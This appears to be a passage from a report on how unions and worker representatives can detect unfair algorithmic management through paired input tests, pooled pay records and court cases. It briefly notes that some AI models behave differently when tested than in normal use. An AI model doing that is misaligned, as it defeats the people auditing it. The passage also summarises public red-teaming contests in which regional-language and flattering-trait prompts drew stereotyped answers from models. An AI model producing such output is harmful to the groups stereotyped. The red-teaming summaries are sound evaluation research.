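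A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to how it reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence at a time from two models' reasoning about primary-school maths problems and had the model write a later sentence again. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, the deleted sentence had mattered. They then asked 80 university graduates 50 questions each, and for each question the participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences had mattered.

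In one problem, a man called James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. For the target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters," the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Most readers would probably choose the earlier sentence that stated the length of each sprint.

Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and every participant got fewer than half the questions right. Neither a background in science or technology nor frequent use of AI helped. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right about 40 per cent of the time. Participants scored 38 per cent on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and 21 per cent, worse than guessing, on reasoning by Qwen3.

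The test is harder in one way than a representative's task. The question already gave the length of a sprint, so the model could recover it after the sentence repeating it was deleted, and deleting a sentence may change the wording of the next step without changing the final answer. A union would ask a broader question, such as whether the strike affected the decision. Even so, if people cannot tell which sentences mattered in a model's reasoning about a simple sprint problem, an official should not conclude that the strike played no part just because the reasoning never mentions it. A better test would be to resubmit the same appeal with the strike left out.

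### Paid participants and real representatives

None of these experiments recruited works council members or union officials. Most participants were people paid to do short tasks online, who differ from representatives in ways that could affect the results in either direction.

Representatives differ from study participants most obviously in time and motivation. In their first three experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat $2.50 or $1.50, so people earned nothing extra for catching a mistake. They cite several studies in which well-rated workers on the same website were as attentive, honest and diligent as university volunteers or commercial survey panels, but a courier representative whose colleagues are losing shifts has a much stronger reason to persist. More effort does not always help. Levy and colleagues offered bonuses for high scores, and people who took longer over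 a question were no more likely to get it right. In the test of the job-matching dashboard, people who spent more time did better, probably because the dashboard displayed the answer to anyone who looked long enough, while the reasoning text in Levy and colleagues' study contained little that could help readers.

Representatives also have colleagues whom they can consult. In the reasoning test, majority answers were right somewhat more often than individual ones but still wrong most of the time, because everyone had the same text and many made the same mistake. A council can do better than a vote if its members know different things. For example, one member may know who has young children and another who was on strike in March.

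Representatives also have a different task from the participants in the loan, parole and property experiments. Those participants used a model to make decisions, and agreeing with it was a reasonable way to complete the task, whereas representatives have to judge the system itself. Goyal and colleagues did not mention fairness until their participants had finished the first ten applicants, but a union official is likely to look for unfairness from the start. That should help the official notice a problem sooner, although the pay-rise experiment suggests that it could also produce more false alarms. Goyal and colleagues also point out that their participants judged applicants one at a time and never saw the whole pool, while a union can collect and compare explanations from dozens of members.

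Finally, representatives and their members know things about the cases that no paid participant could. This matters most for harm (c), the location fault that records 12 couriers as absent. A courier who reads "attendance: −2" after a month in which she turned up for every shift knows the record is wrong, and she may have messages or photographs from those shifts to prove it. She still has to read the explanation, trust her own memory over the app and tell her union. If two or three of the 12 do that, the union can ask the firm to check everyone's location data.

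## What can representatives find by changing an input and comparing the results?

A courier cannot tell from her own experience how the app would have treated her under a different name. To find out, someone has to run her details through the system twice, changing only the name. This takes no programming, and the answer comes from the system itself rather than the firm's account of it.

People who see only their own results can seldom make such a comparison. A woman who asks a chatbot for career advice, for example, does not see what it would have told a man. In a survey of students reported in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), 89 per cent knew that AI can be biased, but only 41 per cent could confirm that they had encountered a biased system, and another 37 per cent were unsure. Most of the students used ChatGPT, and an earlier phase of the same study had found that its output was systematically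 gendered.

### Who chooses the change

A counterfactual explanation states how a person's data would have had to differ for the decision to go the other way, as in "With 10 more hours you would have been accepted." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without the company having to reveal how its model works. In C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice similarly suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the outcome.

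The company chooses which change to describe, and it usually has several options. For example, the courier who collects her children at five scores 59.5, so if the cut-off for booking first were 70, she would need 10.5 more points. Deliveries and high-demand hours each have a weight of 0.35, so 30 more points on either would be enough. The company can truthfully tell her that she would have booked first if she had scored 100 for deliveries instead of 70. It could give every parent a correct explanation about deliveries and never mention high-demand hours.

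With counterfactual access, the union chooses which input to change. It can raise a courier's high-demand hours while keeping her deliveries the same, or test a change the firm would never think to mention. It could find, for example, that a courier would have scored 73.5 if her name had been in Latin script, which no company is likely to volunteer.

Few representatives have this access, although the inspection power in New South Wales may give it to some union officials.

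### How to run a paired test

Suppose the courier firm gives the union a sandbox in which it can invent couriers. A careful test might go like this:

1. Write down the suspicion and the result that would confirm it, before seeing any output.
2. Enter an ordinary courier, ideally with a real member's figures.
3. Submit the same courier twice without changing anything. If the two results differ, the system has some randomness in it, and a single pair will prove little.
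4. Copy the courier, change one input and submit both versions close together, so that no software update comes between them.
5. Try the same change on several other couriers, in case it matters only for some.
6. Save the inputs, outputs and dates.

Changing "Anna" to "Анна" immediately reveals harm (d), the defect with names, because the score drops from 73.5 to 0. Harm (a) shows up when changing the input makes no difference. The union enters two couriers who each missed a shift, recording one as on strike and giving no reason for the other. If both lose the same number of points, the software makes no allowance for strikes. If the form has no place to enter a reason, the union can tell this without comparing scores.

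Representatives can learn much more from a sandbox that returns scores than from one that returns only decisions. Cutting a courier's attendance from 100 to 80 changes whether they book first only if their score is within 2 points of the cut-off. A union that sees only "books first" or "books later" could therefore run dozens of pairs and wrongly conclude that strikes make no difference.

If the union can see scores, it can also check a written description. It submits one courier's data, then resubmits it four times, raising a different input by 10 points each time. If the score rises by 3.5 when deliveries rise by 10, the weight is 0.35. The five submissions recover all four weights. This would have been a quick way to test the percentages that Foodinho gave the Turin unions. A rival could copy a simple formula in the same way, and a company may object for that reason. The obvious answer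 is the works council's duty of confidentiality. A model with thousands of interacting inputs would take far more submissions to copy.

Randomness is the main source of false alarms. If the firm used a language model to decide appeals against lost shifts, the model might give different answers to the same appeal. Suppose it grants a certain appeal 60 per cent of the time, whether or not the courier mentions a strike. If the union submits one version with the strike and one without, the two answers will differ 48 per cent of the time, and in half of those cases the striker will lose. An official who ran only one pair would therefore have roughly a one-in-four chance of finding a penalty for strikers that does not exist. The union would need to run each version about 100 times to have a good chance of detecting a real fall from 60 to 40 per cent without being misled by luck.

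### A birth date and a credit limit

In 2020 a woman over 55 applied to iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, iTutorGroup's software automatically rejected her, but she got an interview when she applied again with a later birth date. She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law. The EEOC (2022) then sued, alleging that the companies behind iTutorGroup had programmed the software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants.

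The companies settled in 2023 for $365,000, and no court ruled on the facts. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023) records that the companies denied every allegation.

If the applicant changed only the birth date, her two applications were a paired test, and age is the natural explanation for the different results. The company might also have needed more tutors by the time she reapplied, which she could have tested by applying a third time with her real birth date. Even without a third application, the pair took her a few minutes and gave the agency something specific to investigate.

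One pair could not show how many people the rule affected or that the age limit differed by sex. A representative with a sandbox could also have found the limits. If the software accepts a woman of 40 and rejects one of 65, five more tests can find the exact age at which rejections begin, because each test halves the remaining range. Repeating the tests for men would have revealed the five-year difference between the limits.

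Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, notes that many commentators called this the agency's first case on AI discrimination in hiring, although the software described in the complaint asked for a date of birth and applied a fixed rule. A rule like that is easy to detect by changing the birth date. The decree forbids the companies to ask for birth dates before offering a job, which blocks the alleged rule but also removes the field the applicant used to test it. If a company estimated age from the year someone left school, an applicant would have to think of changing that year instead.

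The complaints about the Apple Card also began with a comparison. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple replied that he and his wife had a similar experience. Within days the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands', and many people could have taken this as an admission.

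The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, investigated and found no unlawful discrimination (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). Its statisticians used regression on the bank's data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state to compare women and men after allowing for differences in such things as credit history. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The regulator also asked the bank to explain its decisions on the people who had complained to the department, and in each case the bank could point to lawful factors such as income, debts and missed payments.

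Spouses who share a bank account can look very different to a lender. The regulator found couples in which only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. A husband and wife can therefore differ in many inputs besides sex, and any of them could explain the gap between their credit limits. The iTutorGroup applicant avoided this problem because she compared two results for herself.

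Resubmitting the wife's application with her sex changed would probably have made no difference either, because the regulator found that the bank had a programme to keep prohibited characteristics out of its model. Comparing her application with and without her name on the mortgage would have been more informative. It would have shown how much being left off hurt her application, and representatives could then have asked who usually gets left off. The regulator acknowledged that lawful inputs such as income and credit history often reflect past discrimination, and that a lender can perpetuate that discrimination while complying with the law.

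As far as the regulator could tell, the bank had not discriminated unlawfully, but the complaint had some good effects. The bank dropped a rule that had made customers wait six months before appealing against their limits, and the regulator criticised the bank for leaving customers without an explanation. Representatives should be able to ask questions without perfect evidence. They need to know that "he got more than she did" is a reason to ask, and that a company can often explain the difference.

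### How many tests a rare failure takes

Harm (d) affects 1 account in 200. Suppose the union doesn't suspect names and just tests invented couriers at random, hoping that something will go wrong. Each test has a 0.5 per cent chance of triggering the fault and a 99.5 per cent chance of missing it. The chance that n tests find it at least once is:

1 − 0.995ⁿ

For 100 tests this comes to about 39 per cent, so the union would probably find nothing and might reasonably feel reassured. To be 95 per cent sure of finding the fault, it would need about 598 tests. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a good approximation of this number, here 600. A fault that affects 1 account in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests.

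These figures also depend on the invented couriers resembling the real ones. If the union calls them "Test 1" to "Test 598", every name is in Latin script and the fault never appears.

If a member tells a union official that the app seems to treat him worse because of his name, the official needs only one pair of inputs to check. A union with 20 vague suspicions could check them all in an afternoon with about 20 pairs, instead of 598 random tests. Representatives are more likely than an outside programmer to know which people to worry about, and that knowledge can make up for running fewer tests.

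*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports that expert audits often miss serious problems that ordinary users quickly notice, partly because the experts lack the cultural knowledge to know where to look. In *Everyday algorithm auditing*, Shen and colleagues (2021) add that some harms appear only when people use a system in real situations, which a test designed in an office may not reproduce.

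Local knowledge doesn't help with a fault that nobody suspects. If the courier software failed for everyone who opened an account on 29 February, members would be unlikely to guess why, and many random tests would work better.

### When the explanation is a lie

Representatives can also expose a false explanation by comparing results, but not by looking at a single explanation. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) imagine a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour. Since that is illegal, he hides it and gives another reason that fits the person, such as white shoes. The person is wearing white shoes and has been refused, so the explanation matches everything that person can see.

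A company can automate this. Suppose the courier firm secretly stops anyone over 60 from booking first. When a courier asks why, the software generates a new rule that doesn't mention age but gives the same result for that courier. It tells one courier that people with fewer than 65 points for deliveries book later, and another that people with fewer than 50 points for high-demand hours do. Each courier can check their own figures and will find that they match the explanation.

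Le Merrer and Trédan prove that such a rule always exists, so someone with a single explanation can never rule out a lie. Such rules are also easy to find, since exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules that ignore the forbidden input give the right answer for any one person. The firm's lie has to fit only one courier, and it can tell the next courier a different one, whereas the misleading bail explanations that Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote had to fit a whole model.

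People can expose the lie by comparing their cases. If a 35-year-old with 60 points for deliveries books first, the rule about 65 points is false, just as the bouncer's excuse fails when somebody else gets in wearing white shoes. The clearest evidence is what Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair, two cases that match on every legitimate input but get different decisions. They prove that such pairs exist in every system that uses a forbidden input and in no others.

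This works only if the explanation is a rule that applies to everyone. "Your deliveries counted against you" is too vague for another courier's case to contradict. Representatives should ask for a rule specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "nobody with fewer than 65 points for deliveries books first".

Representatives may have to test many pairs before they find an incoherent one. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to predict bad credit risks, using data on 1,000 German bank customers with 24 facts about each. They treated four of the inputs as forbidden and swapped customers' values for those inputs with other customers' values. Swapping all four changed 4.25 per cent of decisions on average, while swapping only the input for sex and marital status changed 0.27 per cent.

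They estimate that a tester who wanted to be 99 per cent sure of catching the network would need 160 pairs if all four inputs changed, and 2,555 if only sex and marital status changed. The formula for rare failures gives lower figures for those average rates, about 110 and 1,700, but testing even that many pairs by hand would be tedious. A company could also block a user who sends hundreds of odd-looking applications, so representatives have good reason to want a legal right to test.

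The experiment is close to a worst case for the tester because the networks returned only yes or no and the researchers chose customers at random. Most customers were presumably far from the borderline, so a small shift in their score made no difference to the decision. A union that could see scores, or that started with couriers close to the cut-off, should need far fewer pairs. But finding no difference, however many pairs it tests, would not prove that the system ignores the forbidden input.

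### What lay testers have found

In 2022 Michelle Lam and colleagues at Stanford University gave 17 people with no technical background a tool for auditing Perspective API, software that many publishers use to score how offensive online comments are. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how the audits worked. Each person rated about 20 comments, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". In about 30 seconds, the tool used these ratings to predict how the same person would rate a much larger collection. The person then picked a topic, looked at where Perspective API's scores differed from the predictions and wrote a report for the developers. An audit of several topics took about half an hour.

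The participants found the same problems as earlier expert audits, and some that those audits had under-reported. According to the abstract of *End-User Audits*, Perspective API was too lenient on veiled forms of hate and too harsh on slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. A programmer who didn't know how people use the words could have run a million comments through the software without recognising either mistake.

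Nobody counted false alarms, which would have been hard without an agreed standard. Participants disagreed about a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected to it only when it was used as an insult, while others objected to any use of it in their community.

Public red-teaming exercises do produce counts. Participants deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and judges decide which of their reports to accept. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, covers a contest to find cultural stereotypes in four language models. It began with 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, who met in Singapore, and continued online with 308 people. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* gives the totals from an earlier contest, held at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023. *Dark and Bright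 Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which 20 people who belong to stereotyped groups each spent up to 45 minutes trying to draw harmful answers from a model.

| Exercise | Participants | Reports or attempts | Accepted or successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 hackers and members of the public | 6,384 | 2,702 (42%) |
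| Singapore, in person, 2024 | 54 experts in language and culture | 2,209 | 1,335 (60%) |
| Singapore, online, 2024 | 308 online participants | 3,104 | 1,887 (61%) |
| Targets of stereotyping, 2026 | 20 people from stereotyped groups | 82 | 52 (63%), and 14 ambiguous |

In Singapore, judges rejected about four in ten reports from both the experts and the online participants, although the experts had half a day and the online participants had 12 days. This rejection rate is the closest the exercises come to measuring false alarms, but it probably overstates how often a union would be wrong. Contestants scored points for successful reports, so they had good reason to submit doubtful ones, while a union that raises false alarms loses credibility with the employer.

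An accepted report is also limited evidence, because it shows only that a model once gave a biased answer. A representative usually has to show that a system treats one group worse than another. Contestants were looking for bad answers and did not have to compare them with answers about another group.

The Singapore contest turned up things that tests in English would have missed. Prompts in regional languages made up 69 per cent of the successful reports. Questions about flattering traits, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well, perhaps because developers had concentrated on blocking insults. Most successes took a single prompt. The contest used models from 2024, and newer ones may well do better on the same questions.

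Other exercises have looked for different kinds of fault. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe one from autumn 2024 that was open to any adult resident of the United States. The 457 people who joined tried, among other things, to get harmful advice out of a meal planner. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues argue that developers' own teams are often too uniform to cover every kind of harm. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes Singapore's second challenge, in which over 80 people from 14 countries looked for leaks of private data.

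Lay people also seem able to judge which systems should be tested first. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, asked 110 people to assess 13 government systems from written scenarios, and their risk ratings broadly matched the severity that experts had assigned. But participants who recognised a bias did not always prioritise fixing it. The participants never used a working system, so the study did not test whether they could have found the faults.

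The 20 people from stereotyped groups found the work mentally and emotionally taxing, and needed nearly seven exchanges with the model per attempt, on average. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that 17 people without AI expertise who audited two real tools for health and education offered insights that traditional audits overlook, but needed a lot of support. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving some of the work to AI agents, which would suggest prompts, point out possible failures and draft the report.

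No exercise in this group asked lay people to tell faulty systems from sound ones by changing inputs. The evidence that they could do it is indirect. In the admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who could change an applicant's details understood the algorithm better, and the iTutorGroup applicant thought of changing her birth date without any training.

### What a sandbox leaves out

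A test copy may differ from the live system. The firm might update one and forget the other, or leave out the settings file with the penalty for missed shifts. The union can check by entering last week's figures for a few members and comparing the results with the scores the app gave them. Some AI models also behave differently in tests than in normal use.

Testing invented couriers in the sandbox cannot reveal harm (c), because the fault is in the location data that reaches the software, and in a sandbox someone types in the locations. The 12 couriers can still run a paired test in the street. One of them stands outside a restaurant beside a colleague whom the app records correctly, and both check in. If the app marks only one of the two present, they swap phones and try again to see whether the fault is tied to the phone or the account.

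Proxies are harder to find this way, because changing one input leaves everything correlated with it unchanged. Suppose the firm added a "has children" box to the sandbox. Ticking it would have no effect, since the formula doesn't use it, and the firm could present this as proof that it treats parents fairly. But parents would still lose points over high-demand hours.

The union can get further by inventing two whole people. One is a parent with 60 for deliveries, 20 for high-demand hours, 90 for customer rating and 90 for attendance. The other has 70, 60, 90 and 100. Their scores are 55 and 73.5. On its own this comparison has the same weakness as that of the Apple Card couples, because several things differ at once. So the union turns the parent into the other courier one step at a time:

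| Change | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | |
| Attendance from 90 to 100 | 56 | 1 |
| Deliveries from 60 to 70 | 59.5 | 3.5 |
| High-demand hours from 20 to 60 | 73.5 | 14 |

High-demand hours account for 14 of the 18.5 points. With a trained model, the union would have to try the steps in more than one order.

But the union invented this parent. Perhaps most parents at the firm have a partner at home in the evening and work as many busy hours as anyone else. If so, few carers lose the 14 points, even though the sandbox correctly shows that a courier like the invented one would. Only the firm's records show how many such couriers there are.

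## What do pooled records of decisions and pay reveal?

A courier who books late cannot tell from her own file whether carers as a group book late, because two-thirds of all couriers do. To find out, someone has to compare many people's results. The firm's outcome records would allow that comparison, and workers who cannot get those records can sometimes pool their own.

### Is the gap more than chance?

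Suppose 80 of the invented firm's 400 couriers have caring duties. In a given week, 16 of them are in the top third, and so are 117 of the other 320. The rates are 20 per cent and 37 per cent. (An audit would probably report them as an impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher.)

The gap could be bad luck. To judge how likely that is, imagine that the firm drew the 133 names from a hat. It would draw about 27 carers on average, but sometimes 23 and sometimes 31. The standard error measures how large a gap between the two rates such a draw typically produces:

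Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the share of all couriers in the top third (0.3325), n₁ is the number of carers and n₂ is the number of other couriers. The standard error is 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points. The observed gap is 16.6 points, about 2.8 standard errors, and a random draw would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tries.

If the firm instead has 40 couriers, eight of them carers, and the rates are the same, the standard error rises to 18.6 points. The gap is then about 0.9 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. One more carer in the top third would raise the carers' rate by 12.5 points. A union could add more weeks of records, but the same people appear every week with much the same scores, so ten weeks of records on 40 couriers provide far less evidence than one week on 400.

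Comparing many groups in a large dataset can produce false alarms. Even in a perfectly fair system, chance produces a gap of at least two standard errors in about one comparison in 20. A union that compares couriers by 20 unrelated characteristics therefore has roughly a six in ten chance of finding at least one such gap. It should write down which groups it is worried about before it opens the file, and check any unexpected gap against a later month's data.

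A gap that isn't due to chance may still be due to a confounder, which is something that differs between the groups and also affects the result. At the courier firm, it might be the district, since couriers in quiet districts get fewer deliveries and so lower scores. The table shows two versions of the firm.

| Couriers in the top third | Carers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1:** busy districts | 10 of 20 (50%) | 106 of 212 (50%) |
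| Quiet districts | 6 of 60 (10%) | 11 of 108 (10%) |
| Whole firm | 16 of 80 (20%) | 117 of 320 (37%) |
| **Version 2:** busy districts | 24 of 60 (40%) | 72 of 120 (60%) |
| Quiet districts | 2 of 20 (10%) | 35 of 200 (18%) |
| Whole firm | 26 of 80 (33%) | 107 of 320 (33%) |

In version 1, carers do as well as their colleagues in the same district. The overall gap arises because three-quarters of carers work in quiet districts. In version 2, carers do worse than their colleagues in both kinds of district, but there is no overall gap because most carers work in busy districts, where scores are higher.

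The firm in version 1 could fairly reply that high-demand hours are not the cause. But if carers choose quiet districts because their children's schools are there, a score that rewards deliveries still disadvantages them. The union would need to ask carers why they work where they do. Calculation can't settle whether the firm can justify the disadvantage, because that is a legal question.

### Getting hold of the records

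Under the GDPR, anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and can get some of it in a format software can read. British law gives people the same rights. Each request covers one person, so a union has to persuade many members to make requests before it can combine the replies.

California and New York let warehouse workers request records of their own work speed. New York also lets them request combined figures for similar employees at the same site, which a worker can use to compare herself with her colleagues without persuading any of them to share their records.

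Workers without such rights can collect what their apps show them. In 2020, shoppers for the US grocery delivery company Shipt suspected that a new pay algorithm had cut their earnings. The researchers Calacci and Pentland worked with a workers' organisation to build the Shipt Calculator, which pooled pay figures from screenshots that shoppers sent in and let them compare the new pay with the old. *Gig2Gether* (2025), a paper on a later data-sharing tool, points out that the calculator handled only wage data and so could show less about shoppers' other difficulties. *FairFare* (2025) presents a similar tool that collects trip data from ride-hailing drivers for union organisers.

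Screenshots contain only what the company chooses to display. An access request can also return data from the company's internal systems, including figures workers have never seen.

### What 258 Uber drivers found

Uber drivers in the UK used to know what share of each fare the company kept, which was 20 per cent at first and later 25. In February 2023 Uber began introducing "dynamic pricing", under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. It also stopped showing drivers the fares and banned them from asking passengers what they had paid. One driver reported earning £32 from a trip for which the passenger had paid £64. But on other trips Uber pays the driver more than the passenger paid, so no driver could tell from a few examples what share Uber normally kept.

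In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) pooled Uber's replies to requests for drivers' data. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, which 258 drivers authorised to request their data. The replies covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each reply contained 40 to 45 files. The trips had no identifying numbers, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by their times.

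Drivers helped decide what to measure. Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a job until the passenger gets out, whereas an employment tribunal's definition includes time spent waiting for a job. At a workshop, 15 drivers compared the two definitions, and one called the graph line based on the tribunal's definition "the real line". Between 2020 and 2024 the drivers earned an average of £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before paying for fuel and insurance.

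Inflation-adjusted hourly pay, including waiting time, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Because an average can change just because different people are driving, the researchers also looked at 114 drivers who had worked throughout both years. Of these, 93 earned less per hour in the second year and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues compare this with the Shipt case, where the new algorithm also affected workers unevenly. Because the effects were uneven in both cases, two workers could have disagreed about whether pay had fallen and each been right about their own pay.

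Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 per cent, and on some trips it kept more than half. When the press had earlier reported shares as high as 47 per cent, a spokesman said that the weekly average was not that high and that Uber's share had been stable for many years. The drivers' records partly support him, because the mean share was still 25 per cent.

But Uber's mean percentage share of fares can stay the same while it keeps more of the total money. Suppose Uber keeps 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare. Its mean share is still 25 per cent, but it keeps £17 of the £50, compared with £12.50 at a flat 25 per cent. The drivers' records show Uber taking a larger percentage of higher fares. The amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 to £11.70.

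Uber calculates a lower figure for its share because it subtracts passenger discounts and charges such as London's congestion fee. The researchers reply that Uber chooses to offer the discounts and that the charges only repay drivers' costs. Subtracting discounts is reasonable, since Uber never receives that money, but drivers cannot tell how much difference this makes because Uber now shows them only a weekly average, not a breakdown for each trip.

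The study is less conclusive about causes. Dynamic pricing directly explains why Uber's share now varies from trip to trip, but a recruitment drive or a fall in demand could also have reduced hourly pay. Binns and colleagues say their design cannot separate these effects.

Their evidence that pay became harder to predict is also mixed. They trained models on one year's trips and tested them on another's. A model trained on trips from 2022 predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average would have, which fits the drivers' complaints. But models trained on trips from 2016 and 2017 predicted 2023 pay fairly well, which would be surprising if dynamic pricing had made all earlier experience useless.

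### Volunteers, gaps and privacy

A company is likely to object to such a study because the workers volunteered for it. The 258 drivers are a tiny part of the roughly 100,000 who drive for Uber in the UK, and people with a grievance are more likely to sign up. Those in the study were also younger, with 58 per cent under 40, compared with 32 per cent of all private-hire drivers in London's official figures. But a 2019 study with a co-author from Uber found that 52 per cent of Uber drivers were under 40, which is much closer to the share in this sample.

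This matters more for some findings than for others. The finding that Uber takes a larger percentage of higher fares is fairly safe, because a driver's resentment does not change what Uber's files record about a fare. The count of 93 drivers who lost and 21 who gained is less safe. Uber sent all the data after the pricing change, and drivers who had lost money from it may have been more willing to take part.

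The courier firm shows how self-selection affects a comparison between groups. Suppose half the couriers outside the top third send the union their records, but only a quarter of those inside it do. The union would find about 11 per cent of carers and 22 per cent of others in the top third, when the true figures are 20 and 37. Both figures are too low, but carers still appear about half as likely as their colleagues to be in the top third. The comparison becomes badly misleading only if unhappy carers are more inclined to respond than other unhappy couriers. A union can reduce that risk by asking everyone at one depot, including those who are content, and by reporting how many refused.

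Incomplete exports are harder to deal with because workers may not notice that anything is missing. In February 2022, the "original fare" in Uber's files stopped matching what passengers had paid, and the commission entries disappeared. The fares matched again once dynamic pricing began. Binns and colleagues discovered this partly by checking the figures with drivers and customers, and they left Uber's share for that year out of the study. Anyone who relied on the column's name would have got wrong results for that year. A union can do the same check by asking a few members about trips or shifts they remember well and comparing their answers with the file.

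One company's records also leave out the work a person does for others. In *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing* (2024), policy experts wanted to know how many hours and jobs people need to earn a living wage. A driver who uses three apps would have to make three requests for records, and the union would need to avoid counting the same hour of waiting three times.

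The strongest objection is privacy, since trip records show where drivers and their passengers have been. Worker Info Exchange kept the raw files in its office on a single laptop that only one senior staff member could use. The researchers received data without names or email addresses, and they could not trace the coded driver numbers back to a person.

At the courier firm, the union also needs to know who has caring duties, and couriers may not want their employer to find out. An outside body, such as a university, could collect that information from the couriers, match it to the firm's rankings and give both sides only the four totals needed to calculate the gap (16, 80, 117 and 320). Totals protect people less well in very small groups. For example, a total for couriers with names in a non-Latin script would cover only two people, and everyone at the firm could identify them.

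### Strikes and illness at Deliveroo

In December 2019, three unions in Bologna sued the delivery company Deliveroo. They had riders' experience of the company's ranking, what riders had told union officials, and the company's web pages, but no large dataset.

Each Monday, riders booked their shifts for the following week. The best-ranked 15 per cent could book from 11am, the next 25 per cent from 3pm and everyone else from 5pm. Riders were ranked on reliability, which fell if they did not log in within the first 15 minutes of a booked shift, and on participation, which depended on how often they were available between 8pm and 10pm from Friday to Sunday.

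Antonio Prisco, a rider, had been in all three groups. He told the court that he could book as many as 40 hours in the first, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third, if any. After he cancelled weekend shifts with less than 24 hours' notice, his reliability dropped from 86 to 81 per cent and he fell from the second group to the third. Silvia Simoncini, a union official, said that riders were reluctant to strike because they expected to lose future work as well as the day's pay. Riders had described the same penalty for illness.

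This is weak statistical evidence because one rider's hours may not be typical. A pooled log of bookings would have shown whether they were. But Deliveroo's own witness agreed that riders in the first group had more choice of shifts, and the company accepted that failing to log in lowered a rider's reliability.

The company disclosed the names of the two figures and roughly what they measured, but never explained how it calculated them. It told the court that late cancellations had no effect, but its website warned riders that they might have one, and its witness eventually conceded that they could.

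Under Italian law, a union alleging discrimination need only present facts, which can include statistics, from which a court can presume that discrimination occurred. The company must then prove that it did not. In its order of 31 December 2020, the Tribunale di Bologna held that the unions had met this requirement. It also held that Deliveroo, which had the information, should have shown how the ranking worked, and it counted the failure to do so against the company.

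Deliveroo argued that a rider who was ill or on strike could log in and refuse every order. The judge, Chiara Zompì, pointed out that riders could log in only from inside the delivery zone, so a rider on strike would still have to go there. Deliveroo also said that it neither knew nor wanted to know why a rider was absent. But its witness said that staff could run a program to correct a rider's figures if the rider had an accident or the site crashed. Zompì concluded that the company could make allowances when it wanted to and had chosen not to make them for strikes, illness or childcare. She found indirect discrimination and ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2023.

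In *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, Carinci calls bans on discrimination a powerful way to make employers disclose their algorithms. The Bologna case supports this only in part. The burden of proof helped the unions win, and unions in Palermo later won against Foodinho without any statistics. But Deliveroo never explained its calculation. It had dropped the ranking two months before the order, and a large company may well prefer paying €50,000 to publishing its methods.

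### Checking records against memory

Harm (c), the location fault, can't be detected from the attendance log alone, because a false absence looks the same as a true one. A union can look for contradictions by comparing the log with the list of deliveries. If the log marks a courier absent from 7pm to 10pm but the list shows that she delivered three orders in those hours, one of the records is wrong.

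This fails if the app gives no orders to people it considers absent. The couriers then have to compare the log with what they remember. A single courier who says she was there has only her memory to set against the app's record. If 12 couriers report the same thing and all have the same model of phone, the union has a pattern and a likely cause. The firm could then correct their attendance records, as Deliveroo did after a crash.

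A full list of scores would also expose harm (d), because anyone who sorted it would see two zeros at the bottom. But if only one courier in ten contributed records, the union would have about a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of the two people affected.

### Logs of what AI agents did

Some software now carries out tasks as well as producing scores. AI agents, for example, browse websites and fill in forms, and they may do something harmful only once in a very large number of runs. Nobody can find such an act in a description of the agent, but it may be in the agent's logs.

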